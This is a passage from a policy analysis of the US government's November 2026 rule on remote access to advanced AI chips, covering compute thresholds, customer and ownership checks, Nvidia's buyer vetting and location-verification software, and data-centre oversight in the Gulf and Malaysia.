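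Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Morrison Foerster quotes the penalty for not doing so as "future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but less so to one that already has all the chips it wants.

BIS made one exception, for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content to users of online shops and social media. The data centre must provide the computing power only for this purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that incorporate generative models do not qualify, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). The exception will be hard to enforce because it depends on what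 the chips are computing, which cloud providers can't see. The rest of the rule avoids this problem because it does not distinguish between training a model and running it.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, since chips installed there have not left the country. As National Law Review points out, it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Texas. Under the January 2024 draft, the provider in Texas would have had to report a large training run by that customer.

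### Twelve million TPP in chips and FLOP

A chip's TPP comes from its peak speed and the length of the numbers it handles:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions × bit length

In a multiply-accumulate step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Engineers count this as two operations, which explains the factor of 2. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. It performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so the TPP is the same. TPP therefore avoids the September 2024 draft's problem with number formats.

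At 15,832 per H100, a data centre exceeds the 12 million threshold with 758 H100s. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also exceed it, as would five racks of 72 B200s each. The September 2024 draft's threshold for reporting a cluster was about 133 times as high.

At 40 per cent of their peak, 758 H100s running for 90 days perform:

758 × 9.895 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

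This is roughly a quarter of the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The chips would need nearly 13 months to reach the EU figure, so a customer at the US threshold is far from a frontier training run.

The low threshold makes it harder to split a training run among suppliers. A restricted company that wanted 20,000 H100s without triggering the licence requirement would have to rent them from at least 27 data centres with no links between them, and find a way to train one model across all of them. If the threshold were 10,000 chips, three data centres would be enough.

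But TPP measures computing capacity rather than the amount of computation performed. A company that rents 700 H100s for two years stays below the threshold and can perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. A company that rents 800 for a week exceeds the threshold but can perform only about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP at the same utilisation, roughly a ninetieth as much. To estimate how large a model a customer could have trained, regulators would also need to know how long each rental lasted.

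### Who has to tell whom

A note to section 744.24 sets out how a seller can show that it did not know of a forbidden use. The seller must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the seller is presumed to know of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

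A January 2026 BIS policy on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, already required buyers to run rigorous customer checks against unauthorised remote access as a licence condition. The November rule goes further by making sellers collect evidence of such checks.

The table shows how information moves under the rule.

| Who provides it | To whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
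| Data-centre customer | Data centre | Its owners and whoever controls it | During the data centre's checks |
| Data centre | Seller of chips or servers | Information about those checks | Before the sale |
| Seller | Data centre | Notice that restricted use would need a licence | When shipping without a licence |
| Seller | BIS | The information about customer checks | When BIS asks for it |
| Seller | BIS | A report on use for a recommender system | When relying on that exception |
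| Data centre | BIS | A licence application | Before starting restricted use, or within 90 days if it has already begun |
| Seller | BIS | Monthly reports on certain deliveries in five countries | By the first business day of the next month |

The monthly reports are part of a separate licence requirement. BIS now requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but other firms list only the five countries. A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States needs no licence in those five countries if the supplier reports the delivery.

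National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what each report contains:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number and export classification
- its TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction

If Microsoft put 10,000 chips into a data centre in Malaysia, BIS would learn of it within about a month. Over time the reports would form part of the register of chip sales that Heim and colleagues had recommended. But the reports would cover only deliveries, so BIS could see where the chips went but not how much computing each cloud customer used. American operators also remain subject to section 744.24, which WilmerHale notes has no exception for them.

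Under the presumption about refusals, a data centre that withholds its customer checks may lose its supply of chips. This gives the US government some power over companies that no US court could order to produce their records. The Vienna Document had no comparable penalty, and when Russia turned away inspectors, its neighbours could only draw their own conclusions. However, the presumption treats a data centre whose contracts forbid it to share customer details the same as one that is hiding a Chinese tenant.

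BIS has ways to check what it receives, but the Megaspeed case suggests they are slow. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It later asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by June 2025. US officials also inspected the Singapore company in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they need the operator's records to learn who uses them over a network, and those records may name only an intermediary.

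### Tracing ownership

The rule determines a company's nationality by its headquarters and ultimate parent, not its place of registration. This deals with the easiest cases, such as Alibaba, which is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou. Any subsidiary Alibaba controls counts as Chinese, however many holding companies are in between.

A shell company is harder to trace. Suppose a firm in Singapore with two employees rents 2,000 H100s, and its only registered shareholder is a Singaporean who secretly holds the shares for a Chinese developer. The company register shows no Chinese parent, so the data centre could unknowingly give the chip seller false information. The data centre might learn more by asking who pays the bills, who guarantees the contract and where the administrators log in from. It is also suspicious for a two-person company to spend millions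 of dollars on computing.

Minority stakes can raise a problem even when their owners disclose them. If a Chinese internet company owns 15 per cent of a Malaysian AI developer, the note on customer checks appears to require the data centre to find this out, since it covers any ownership. But the licence requirement depends on the ultimate parent, and a 15 per cent shareholder is not normally a parent. Holland & Knight thinks the note extends the idea of an ultimate parent to include control, while Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies owned or controlled from restricted countries. If Jones Day is right, the seller would have to know about board seats and vetoes as well as shares.

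Other rules use percentages, such as the 25 per cent stake in the January 2024 draft. A BIS rule of September 2025 extended restrictions on listed companies to firms in which they held at least 50 per cent, but BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Percentages are easier to apply but also easier to avoid, because investors can act together while each stays below the threshold, as four with 12 per cent each could.

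Ownership shares also reveal little about who controls an investment fund. Chinese investors might provide 60 per cent of the money in a fund that owns an AI developer, yet have no vote on how the manager runs it. In another fund, a Chinese manager might put in 1 per cent and make every decision. A data centre operator that asks only about shares would flag the first fund and miss the second. To judge control, it would need the fund's partnership agreement, which investors usually keep confidential.

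Reselling adds companies between the chip and its user. Suppose Dell sells servers to a Malaysian data centre, which rents them to a cloud company in Singapore. The cloud company rents them to a developer in Thailand, which trains a model for a bank in Shanghai. Dell is four contracts away from the bank, and no company in between has a Chinese owner. According to Holland & Knight, BIS nevertheless counts computing power as "for" a restricted company when the customer trains models for that company or provides models to it. (BIS calls these "super intelligence" models, the US government's name for AI since September 2026.) To be sure of its legal position, Dell would need to know who the Thai developer's clients are, but the developer has no contract with Dell and good commercial reasons not to tell it.

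A large developer could have thousands of clients. If supplying a model to one Chinese company is enough to make a cluster's computing power count, a data centre would have to ask its customers who they sell to as well as who owns them. BIS could make this manageable by stating what share of a customer's work must be for restricted companies for the computing power to count.

An older provision, section 744.23, has required a licence since 2023 for chips exported "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS now interprets this to include cases where the Chinese company remotely uses more than 50 per cent of a data centre's computing power. This test and the 12 million TPP threshold can give different results. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s is below 12 million TPP but uses more than half the capacity. One that rents 1,000 of 100,000 is above 12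 million TPP but uses only 1 per cent. On BIS's interpretation, both arrangements can require a licence.

### The dispute over legal authority

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that renting out computing power was not an export and fell outside the export regulations, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

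The 2023 provision did not clearly change that. In October 2023, BIS wrote that it was concerned about China using rented computing power to undermine the controls and was still considering a regulatory response. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* takes this as an admission that the rules did not yet cover such rentals. But in the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS says that section 744.23 was never limited to physical delivery and that companies that violated it should voluntarily disclose the violations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals "contestable".

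The 2023 statement makes BIS's account of the past hard to accept, at least for ordinary rentals. A data centre operator that read the earlier guidance and took Chinese customers had good reason to think this was lawful. The invitation to disclose also puts companies in an awkward position, because those that come forward give BIS evidence of conduct that a court might later find was lawful.

BIS has a better argument about future sales than about chips that a foreign data centre already owns. Section 744.24 attaches conditions to the export of hardware, which BIS clearly has the power to license, and BIS already controls some exports according to their end use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in the rule. For chips already owned, BIS has to argue that a new tenant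 amounts to a new transfer of the hardware, and WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence for existing services would lift.

Congress has considered settling the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of controlled items through internet or cloud services. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that a Senate version, S. 3519, has sponsors from both parties, including Tom Cotton and Ron Wyden. The bill has not become law.

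The bill weakens BIS's legal case for the rule in one respect. Its House sponsor, Michael Lawler, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, and WilmerHale says BIS argued for the bill. A company that challenged the rule in court could ask why BIS wanted a power it now says it already had. BIS could reply that it wanted certainty, or a broader power. The bill would cover access to controlled items in general, including chips inside the United States, whereas the rule covers only hardware that has gone abroad.

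### What the rule replaced

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in the last days of the Biden administration. The Diffusion Rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Companies in 18 allied countries could receive unlimited quantities, and arms-embargoed countries could expect to be refused licences. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer each year needed no licence.

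Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. The repeal removes the country groups, a control on the trained parameters of some AI models, and a scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance. The administration withdrew a tiered draft replacement in March 2026. The November rule has no size tiers. Its main control applies one threshold in every foreign country, and the five-country requirement applies to any quantity.

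The Diffusion Rule had one feature closer to confidence-building than anything in its successor. A country in the middle group could up to double its allocation if its government made security commitments to Washington. The terms were unequal, but they gave governments a reason to negotiate about computing capacity. Under the November rule, companies do most of the negotiating and BIS supervises. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Host governments object to this.

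### The case for the rule and the case against

BIS (2026) argues that the rule brings controls on remote access into line with controls on shipments. This argument is sound for training, because a developer can train the same model on 10,000 rented chips as on 10,000 it owns, and a control on purchases alone will mainly change where the chips are. The rule also moves checks on customers to before the sale. Had it been in force earlier, Nvidia would have needed information about Megaspeed's customers before shipping the chips, instead of supplying sales records to investigators afterwards. The rule stops short of the total ban on rentals that Egan and Heim opposed in 2023, since BIS can license Chinese customers.

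Lawyers who advise suppliers have raised several objections. WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low, at less than half the Diffusion Rule's limit for a small order. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites may have to consider separating the computing power they rent to restricted companies from the rest. Katten warns that the rule affects companies that finance data centres as well as those that run them. It is unclear what counts as a link between sites, or how much work for a Chinese client is too much.

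The cost of identifying large customers is probably modest. Few companies rent 758 H100s from the same data centre, and an operator should know who they are anyway. Tracing owners with stakes of any size, identifying customers' clients, and possibly adding up the use of many small tenants are expensive because these tasks are open-ended. A cautious operator may find it cheaper to turn away any customer with a Chinese investor. The rule would then restrict far more computing than BIS intended, and BIS would learn nothing about the customers turned away.

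### Information collected in order to refuse

The US government receives all the information in this system. The Chinese government receives none of it, and Malaysia and Singapore receive only what Washington decides to share. *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* (Moroses, 2026) reports that China called the rule contrary to what the US and Chinese leaders had agreed. The rule appeared on the day President Trump left for a trip to Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

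The rule could still reduce fears on the American side. If BIS knew how many chips Chinese companies rented abroad, US officials would not have to assume the worst. But companies have a strong reason to withhold the most useful facts. A Chinese developer that reveals its ownership of a Singapore subsidiary may lose access to its chips, whereas a state that declared a tank battalion under the Vienna Document kept it. Honest answers will come mainly from customers with nothing to lose, and US officials will have reason to suspect that the others are hiding something.

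Politics also affects how the government uses what it learns. ETV Bharat reports that Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington uses or holds back information about their companies' computing depending on the state of trade talks, and so see little reason to encourage candour.

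Parts of the system could, however, help two governments exchange data on computing capacity. They would need a common unit, a rule for counting connected sites and a way to assign each cluster to a country, and BIS has now written a version of all three. Its monthly reports also show what a short declaration of chip deliveries might contain. The governments could exchange totals by country without naming any customer.

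BIS could also license a Chinese company to rent 2,000 H100s in Malaysia, on condition that the data centre reported its chip-hours every quarter to both Washington and Beijing. The company would then have a reason to disclose its use of the chips, whereas the present incentive is to hide it. This would require Washington to tolerate some Chinese use of American chips and Beijing to accept a US agency deciding how much.

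## Nvidia's checks on buyers and the tracking of chips after sale

The November 2026 rule requires chip sellers to gather evidence about a data centre's customers before shipping chips. Nvidia had already been checking its Asian buyers for months. Two weeks after BIS announced the rule, Nvidia said many foreign cloud providers would have to run software that shows where their chips are. The company probably knows more than most governments about who holds AI chips, but it publishes very little of this. Most of what outsiders know about its checks comes from unnamed people who spoke to newspapers.

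### The approved list and the 51 per cent instruction

Three people told the Financial Times in July 2026 that Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of Asian companies that may buy its AI chips, after stricter checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, Nair reports in *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*. More than half of its previous customers, neoclouds in particular, failed the first review, though they can change their practices and reapply. Nvidia's staff now visit data centres, verify contracts and interview end users, and the Commerce Department oversees the work.

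Nvidia can confirm from a visit that the chips are in the building, and from a contract who has agreed to pay for them. A shell company with real chips and a real contract could pass both checks, though it would find the interview harder. All three checks cover only the day on which Nvidia carried them out, so they would not reveal a tenant that the provider took on later.

On 3 November the Financial Times, citing five people, reported that Nvidia had also told cloud providers to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers (The Vanguard USA, 2026). According to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, sales staff and regional managers gave the instruction orally over the summer, and it applies worldwide but only to future contracts. A Singapore provider complained that it was hard to find enough customers who were neither Chinese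 nor American.

Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Its statement, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, said that US policy encourages clouds "to win business everywhere they can". CNBC went further than the Financial Times and attributed a similar limit to Nvidia itself, reporting that the company had said it would not supply customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. CNBC also reported that, after the November rule, companies that sell Nvidia's chips told neoclouds to drop all Chinese customers. That demand is stricter than the rule, which allows restricted companies up to 12 million TPP without a licence.

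The accounts also differ on what the provider has to count. The Financial Times refers to services, TechRadar to revenue and CNBC to chips. If Chinese customers rented 45 per cent of a provider's chips and paid 50 per cent more per chip than other customers, they would bring in 55 per cent of its revenue, so the provider would pass the chip version and fail the revenue version. Like BIS's own 50 per cent test, every version limits the Chinese share without capping the amount of compute. A provider with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 to Chinese developers and comply.

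Nvidia's own announcement of 30 November is much firmer evidence. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would apply the remote-access rule worldwide, appoint a chief compliance officer and continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedures.

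| Measure | Who reported it | Nvidia's position |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list in Asia, with visits, contract checks and interviews | Financial Times, from three unnamed people | No immediate comment |
| At least 51 per cent of services to non-Chinese customers | Financial Times, from five unnamed people | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| No sales to providers that rent over half of their chips to Chinese companies | CNBC, which attributes it to Nvidia | No written version published |
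| Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States; site checks after delivery | Nvidia | Announced on 30 November 2026 |

### Megaspeed and Super Micro

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company studied all the deployments of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that US authorities are investigating, and "counted every one" of its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which quotes him, also cites research by the nonprofit C4ADS that links Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases.

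On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which means the company needs a licence to buy controlled US technology. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other firms are or will become involved in diverting chips, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Commerce did not state that Megaspeed had diverted anything, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia CEO Huang told Congress that to the best of his knowledge the company did not divert chips to China, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Huang tells Congress he didn't compromise national security* (2026).

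Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after the Commerce Department asked for Nvidia's sales records, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments summarised in Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). The timing suggests that the government's questions did more to end the sales than Nvidia's own checks. Huang also had a personal relationship with a senior Megaspeed executive. Huang denies having knowingly given the executive confidential information, but outsiders cannot tell from a private check whether such a tie affected a decision.

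Bloomberg later traced a Blackwell rack to a Shanghai data centre, according to Thomas in *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle*, although the United States has never allowed Nvidia to export Blackwell systems to China. A company that works at the site had pledged equipment including the rack as collateral for a $14 million loan. Bloomberg identified the machine by entering a serial number from the loan documents in a public warranty database. The borrower provides services to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg could not establish how the rack reached China or whether Megaspeed had diverted it.

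At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about the count (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Shanghai rack does not prove that he lied, because Nvidia may have correctly counted all the chips that Megaspeed showed it, and the rack may have come from another buyer. In that case, however, the count was poor evidence for the claim Huang used it to support, because it did not cover later movements or chips that other companies had bought.

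The Super Micro case concerns an earlier link in the supply chain. In 2026, US prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China, The Vanguard USA reports. If the allegations are true, interviews with neoclouds in Singapore would have missed the scheme, because the smugglers worked for a large manufacturer that Nvidia had good reason to supply.

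Diverting chips is profitable enough to attract people who can prepare for a site visit. According to TechRadar, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $600,000 internationally, and one reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026. Nvidia called the diversion that authorities and journalists had found insignificant, a drop in the ocean beside China's existing capacity, in a statement quoted in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from a Georgetown University research centre, calls diversion indisputable but its volume unknown. The two claims are compatible because Nvidia's covers only detected diversion.

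### How a chip can show where it is

A site visit is expensive to repeat. Location verification lets someone check a chip from a distance, as often as they like, by combining proof of the chip's identity with a limit on how far away it can be:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
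3. The server checks the signature against the chip's public key. Since the number was new, nobody could have recorded the answer in advance.
4. The server measures how long the exchange took and converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

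A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables bend, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out Shanghai, because Shanghai is about 3,800 km away and a reply from there over fibre would take at least 38 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not rule out Guangzhou, which is only about 800 km away. The verifier would need a reply in under 8 milliseconds, or a second server whose circle excludes Guangzhou. A determined smuggler might also use radio links, in which signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond. To allow for this, the verifier has to widen the 1,000 km circle to 1,500 km.

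A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than a signal can travel the distance. This assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's key and copied it to another machine. A slow reply is ambiguous, since the chip could be far away or the network could be congested. If there is no reply, the chip may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off or in a warehouse.

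For this reason, CSET treats the method as a source of leads for physical inspectors to follow up. Its researchers compared ways of locating chips by how well they could verify a location, how accurate and secure they were, and how easy they were to repeat. They preferred these signals to video inspections, inventory software and having owners send chips in for inspection. The cost would be "feasible but non-trivial", and they think the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

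Location verification can help catch smugglers, but it cannot enforce the remote-access rule because a chip's location does not show who is using it or what they are running on it. If a Chinese developer rents 5,000 chips in Malaysia and trains a model on them, every chip will correctly show that it is in Malaysia.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that customers would install themselves. A small program on each server sends data on power, temperature, errors and chip use to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer sees it on a dashboard. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* describes an optional location check that compares response times.

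The service also checks that chips are genuine. Nvidia says the program collects measurements from the chip, which signs them with certificates stored on it. A remote Nvidia service compares the measurements with the values expected for untampered firmware and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. This check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service lists chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but does not verify that they are genuine.

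Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, according to Tom's Hardware. The software covers more than 100,000 chips. A single 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Oracle was for more than two million, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 50% of Nvidia's data center revenue comes from three customers*. Since customers install the software themselves, a provider with 10,000 chips could enrol 9,000 and sell the rest. Nvidia or BIS would notice only by comparing the dashboard with a list of the provider's purchases.

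The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require such a check on advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Chipmakers would also have to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

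The bill is not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the final defence authorisation bill. Congress still has to pass that package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The act's effect will depend on which mechanism Commerce chooses. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, written statements by companies, and location signals. A written statement would add almost nothing to existing paperwork, because it relies on the word of the company under suspicion. Rehman objects that the "periodic" inspections the bill allows would give a dishonest operator time to prepare, and wants inspections to be random or at very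 short notice. Short notice would help, but advance warning is less useful to an operator that has sold its chips than to one hiding something, because the seller has to produce the missing chips and inspectors who check serial numbers should notice substitutes.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could of course do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but it decided to require location software eight months after the association's statement, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

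### Hidden access, spying and remote shutdown

Nvidia has publicly objected to kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and to backdoors, which would give someone hidden access to it. In August 2025 it argued that both would create openings for hackers, and that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). The argument is sound, but location verification needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. A chip can sign a number without hiding this from its owner, and Infobae points out that the bill would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off.

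Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors, and has released the source code of its monitoring program, which can read data but cannot change a machine's settings. A Chinese security reviewer could use the code to check what the program sends, but would still have to trust the chip's firmware, which produces the signatures.

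Congressman Foster's plans give Chinese officials a better reason to worry that location tracking is a first step towards remote shutdown. Foster, a sponsor of the tracking bill, intends to propose a law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect, so the US government could stop a chip from working by refusing to renew its licence.

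Fleet Intelligence collects data on power draw, chip use and traffic between chips, much the same signals that Heim and colleagues proposed for workload classification. A developer might fear that Nvidia could use this data to tell when the developer was training a large model. Monitoring systems can also leak data. In October 2026, a report linked 32 restricted B300 chips to China Telecom through an exposed monitoring tool, according to The Vanguard USA. A location check needs only a signature and a time, so a government that wanted to reassure customers could require those and make the rest of the data optional.

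### Registers and published totals

Nvidia's private checks give other governments little to rely on. The company has not published its approved list or the standards for joining it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rejected neocloud was hiding a Chinese owner or had kept poor records. Nvidia also earns money from every buyer it approves. When reporters asked Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about the 51 per cent instruction, she said she had not heard of the report and asked for a "transparent" business environment. Chinese officials cannot check compliance with an oral instruction that Nvidia will not confirm.

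Inspectors could check chips against a register that records each chip's serial number, public key, owner and intended location, along with every later sale. If a chip registered in Johor failed to respond to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, inspectors would know which building to visit. Even without a register, a single serial number can reveal a lot, as with the Shanghai rack. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, however many times it is sold. Data centres could supply a second record, since Mondaq already advises them to know which chips their tenants keep there, who owns them and who uses them.

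Who trusts the register will depend on who keeps it. Nvidia knows what it has sold, but it has a commercial interest in finding few missing chips. CSET suggests that BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party could be responsible for the register, and that a third party certified by BIS should run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. That would address Nvidia's conflict but not Chinese distrust of BIS. The register would reassure both the US and Chinese governments only if both approved the body that kept it.

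Published totals would reveal less about individual companies and would reach every government at once. Nvidia's accounts already contain some of this information. According to Eastland, they show $2.4 billion of sales to China in the three months to October 2026, but that could represent many cheap chips or a few expensive ones. The accounts also do not name large customers, three of which provided about 53 per cent of data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

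Suppose Nvidia published its quarterly deliveries of each chip type to each country, and reported 40,000 H100s for Malaysia. Running at 40 per cent of peak performance for 90 days, these chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A foreign ministry could conclude that, at that efficiency, the new deliveries would support at most one training run of that size per quarter, regardless of who rented the chips. To estimate the country's total capacity, it would have to add earlier deliveries and other makers' chips, and allow for smuggling in either direction. Reconciling sales with declared stocks would also require information from the data centres.

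In a country with one large buyer, a national total would reveal that company's purchases to its competitors. Nvidia could publish such figures a few months late, or combine them with those of neighbouring countries.

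## Data centres in the Gulf and Malaysia

*Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners* cites Malaysia's trade ministry as saying that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, rents data-centre space and brought in its own servers and AI chips. Malaysia has authority over the building, Singapore has authority over the parent company, and the United States controls exports of the chips. If some of the users are in China, a fourth government is involved. US officials therefore depend on people abroad to tell them what the machines are doing. The US government has tried to get this information through advance approval of data centres, a contract between two companies, and conditions on chip licences. Malaysia is preparing its own disclosure law.

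### Approving data centres in advance

In October 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End-User programme for countries where advanced chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo. Once BIS had approved a data centre, exporters could ship chips there without a separate licence for each order. The rule in the Federal Register required applicants to supply, among other things:

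- the company's owners and subsidiaries, and its dealings with governments, armed forces and companies on US restricted lists
- its current and potential customers, "absent a legal prohibition or other such exceptional circumstances"
- how much compute each type of use would require
- the network layout, the security of the site and the rules for staff access
- a plan to keep Chinese equipment and suppliers out of the data centre

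Four US departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) would review each company's application. The company had to agree in writing to on-site reviews by US officials, and the host government had to approach the US government with assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely.

An approved data centre would report to BIS every January and July. It would list the chips it held, when they had arrived and who had received them, how it was using its compute, and what each current customer was doing with it. Reviewers could check the chip list against exporters' records and the racks in the building. The customer list was weaker because it was compiled after the fact and covered only current customers. A developer that trained a model from January to March might have left before the July report, and BIS would then find it only by examining older records.

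According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS would have published the name and location of each approved data centre in the export regulations, but the reports on chips and customers would have gone only to BIS.

BIS expected about ten applications to the programme. A year later, *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) examined four of the largest Gulf projects, all obvious candidates, and found no publicly reported approval for any of them. The programme was probably little used, if at all. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 revised it, and the November 2026 rule on remote access abolished it, according to Holland & Knight. No general scheme of twice-yearly reports remains, but BIS can still write reporting and inspection terms into individual licences, and it keeps a list of approved chip recipients in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

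### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the leading AI company in the UAE, in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. Because US officials were concerned about G42's past ties to Huawei and other Chinese companies, Microsoft and G42 signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, although the US and UAE governments had a say in the negotiations.

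Microsoft and G42 have not published the text of their agreement, but Chavez reconstructs the main terms from public statements and press reports. G42 promised to comply with US export law and to screen customers to exclude Chinese entities. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties and take the dispute to arbitration in London, which keeps it out of UAE courts.

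Microsoft can enforce a contract like this where US officials cannot act, because G42 has agreed to arbitration and no US court needs authority over it. But Microsoft is also an investor that profits when G42 grows, and it sits on the committee that would have to find a violation. A sceptical third government would want to see at least the committee's findings, which are private.

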